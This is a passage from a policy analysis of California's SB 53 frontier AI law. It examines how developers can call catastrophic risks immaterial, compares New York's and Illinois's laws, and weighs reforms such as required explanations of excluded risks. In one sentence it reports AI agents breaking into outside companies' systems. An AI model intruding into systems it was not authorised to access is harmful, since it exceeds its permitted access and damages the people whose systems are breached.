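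Employees provide a different check. Suppose managers call the 1-in-5,000 risk of a chemical attack immaterial, and the scientist who led the tests reports it to the Attorney General. A court could find both that the managers' public statement was reasonable and that the scientist had reasonable cause to believe the danger was serious enough to report. The company would then owe no penalty for the statement, but it could not punish the scientist for reporting the risk. The state would also have learned about a risk that the company did not have to disclose.

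### Weaknesses in the checks

The good-faith exception covers more as the threshold becomes less certain. If respectable lawyers could place the threshold anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a company that calls a 1-in-5,000 risk immaterial has probably taken a reasonable position, even if a court later disagrees. The exception doesn't excuse a company that violates its own framework, but a company that expects to rely on its own judgment can write a framework with few specific promises.

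Nobody routinely checks that judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation observed that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and predicted that it would reach only fairly egregious cases. A decision that a risk is immaterial is particularly hard to detect, because the resulting document may never mention the risk.

The evidence behind a developer's judgment may also disappear. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53 requires developers to keep information for five years only if they redacted it from a published document. That rule would not stop a company from deleting the analysis behind a judgment it never published.

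No agency has the power to define "foreseeable" or "material". Cal OES can adopt regulations only to designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of California's incident-reporting rules. An earlier version of the bill gave the Attorney General broader authority, but only over which developers the law applied to, not which risks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded the removal of that authority in September 2025.

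The Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions has the same limitation. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets a definition and whether a simpler test would work. "Catastrophic risk" would do badly on both criteria, since an outsider can check a company's revenue far more easily than its estimate of a future disaster. The Legislature can amend the definition at any time, but no official has to raise the subject.

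### Flexibility and verification

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against using SB 53 as a model for federal law. One of its criticisms matters less in California because, as the group acknowledged, active state legislatures can probably update their laws when necessary, whereas Congress may take years. Its criticism about verification applies equally to state and federal law. The group quoted the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which concluded from the history of tobacco that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort what the public understands.

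The group also objected that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty to reduce it. This is correct if the company promised little in its framework, but a large frontier developer must provide any specific safeguards it has promised.

Defenders of flexible rules emphasise how quickly AI changes. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) calls the choice between acting too early and too late an "evidence dilemma" and presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

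On this view, leaving "material" undefined has some advantages. If legislators had set a threshold in 2025, they would have based it on what they knew before AI agents began breaking into outside companies' systems.

*Trust but Verify* argues for combining flexibility with "independent accountability" rather than leaving discretion unchecked, and says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. It therefore disagrees with the critics mostly about whether SB 53 is a sound foundation. Its writing group included people who have since joined Cal OES and Anthropic, so its ideas may influence both the agency that receives the reports and a company that must send them.

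The evidence dilemma is a good reason not to set a probability threshold in law yet, but it does not justify letting developers keep their estimates private. If a company dismisses a risk before writing anything the public or the state will see, SB 53 cannot produce evidence about that risk.

### Likelihood in other laws

New York first tried a stricter approach and then adopted California's phrase. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). But it also required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Forum's summary of SB 53. An attack with a 1-in-5,000 chance of happening would probably have failed that test,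 and whether it would meet SB 53's test is an open question.

The amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed that article and replaced it with one based on transparency. The new definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", as quoted in the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's legislators also copied California's finding on due care. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that penalties for repeat offenders are somewhat higher than California's, at up to $3 million for each later violation.

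Illinois kept the phrase in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in California and New York. But SB 315 adds an outside check by requiring large frontier developers to hire independent auditors starting in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

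Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that auditors under the Illinois law must evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with it, assess the developer's internal controls and identify material deviations. An auditor might therefore discover that a company had dismissed a danger without recording a reason. It is less clear whether an auditor could reject a well-documented judgment that a 1-in-5,000 risk was immaterial, because the audit concerns compliance and the Illinois definition, like California's, doesn't specify when a risk is material.

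Illinois also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it occurred. This reduces how certain a developer must be about what happened, but not how likely or severe a catastrophe must be for the risk to count.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and to justify those criteria. The developer still chooses what level of risk to accept, and an acceptable risk can be material. But it must give regulators its reasons for accepting a risk, whereas SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to explain why it considers a risk immaterial.

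### Possible reforms

The simplest reform would be for the Legislature to declare every yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 material. The managers and the scientist would then have to agree that a risk of 1 in 5,000 is material. The difficulty is measuring the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist, since experts have no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even a model's ability to help with weapons.

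If the law set a fixed threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, a company whose experts gave estimates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 could defend a figure above or below it. A company whose first estimate was 1 in 9,000 could avoid its duties by changing one doubtful assumption to get 1 in 11,000. The threshold would also mean little unless the law specified the period it covers, how to treat safeguards and how to combine related risks.

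A list of factors could settle those points without setting a number. The Legislature could require developers to weigh likelihood against severity, estimate the risk both with and without safeguards, add related dangers together and disregard help available only from rival models. This would impose little burden and would address three of the six ways a developer could define a danger away. But two companies could consider the same factors and reach opposite conclusions. A long list might even strengthen the good-faith defence, because a company could point to every factor it had considered.

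Rulemaking power would let an agency revise the test as evidence improved. Arnold and Llerena recommend narrow authority to refine the rules on incidents and on unreleased models. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models, developers, incidents and parts of a framework the law covers. Authority to interpret "foreseeable and material" would go further. Cal OES could then publish examples of material risks, such as a model that repeatedly corrects errors that would have stopped an amateur from making a nerve agent.

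An agency would need experts to write such rules well, and Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that states often lack the resources and expertise for national security questions. If the agency relied on the companies for advice, they could influence the standard it applied to them. The Institute for Security and Technology had a similar concern about the federal proposal, under which a government centre would develop the missing measurements with the companies it measured. Rulemaking can also narrow a law, because an agency that set the threshold too high would give every developer an official reason to stay silent about a risk.

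The most promising reform would require large frontier developers to explain which risks they exclude and why. A developer would list the dangers it had considered in each of the Act's three categories and explain why it judged any of them immaterial. Each entry would give the estimated probability, the period it covers, the safeguards taken into account and the comparison used. The company could send sensitive details to Cal OES in confidence. In the chemical-weapon example, readers would learn that the company had estimated a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 and judged it too small to be material. They could then dispute the estimate, the threshold or both.

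This duty would make all six ways of avoiding a danger easier to detect, because even a missing assessment would leave a visible gap in the list. The Legislature considered a similar duty in July 2025, in a draft that would have required developers to explain how they excluded models from their safety protocols.

Companies would have reason to resist, because a written risk estimate of 1 in 5,000 could become the main evidence against them in a lawsuit after a disaster. Their lawyers might therefore advise vaguer language or fewer tests. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to anonymise and combine some reports, so that the law does not punish those that investigate most thoroughly. Minimum requirements for assessments and a duty to keep the analysis behind each exclusion would also help, because without them companies could fill the list with standard text.

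Political support matters too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding proposals for regulating frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. A duty to explain exclusions would add fairly little to a disclosure law, and Illinois has shown that a legislature can now pass an audit requirement too.

Congress might handle this differently. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, closely follows the state laws' requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Licensed outside auditors would judge whether a company's mitigations were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own framework, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.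 That would give outsiders more say over the substance of a company's decisions than Illinois appears to. But the draft would also override state laws on developing frontier models, so California might lose the chance to improve its own definition.
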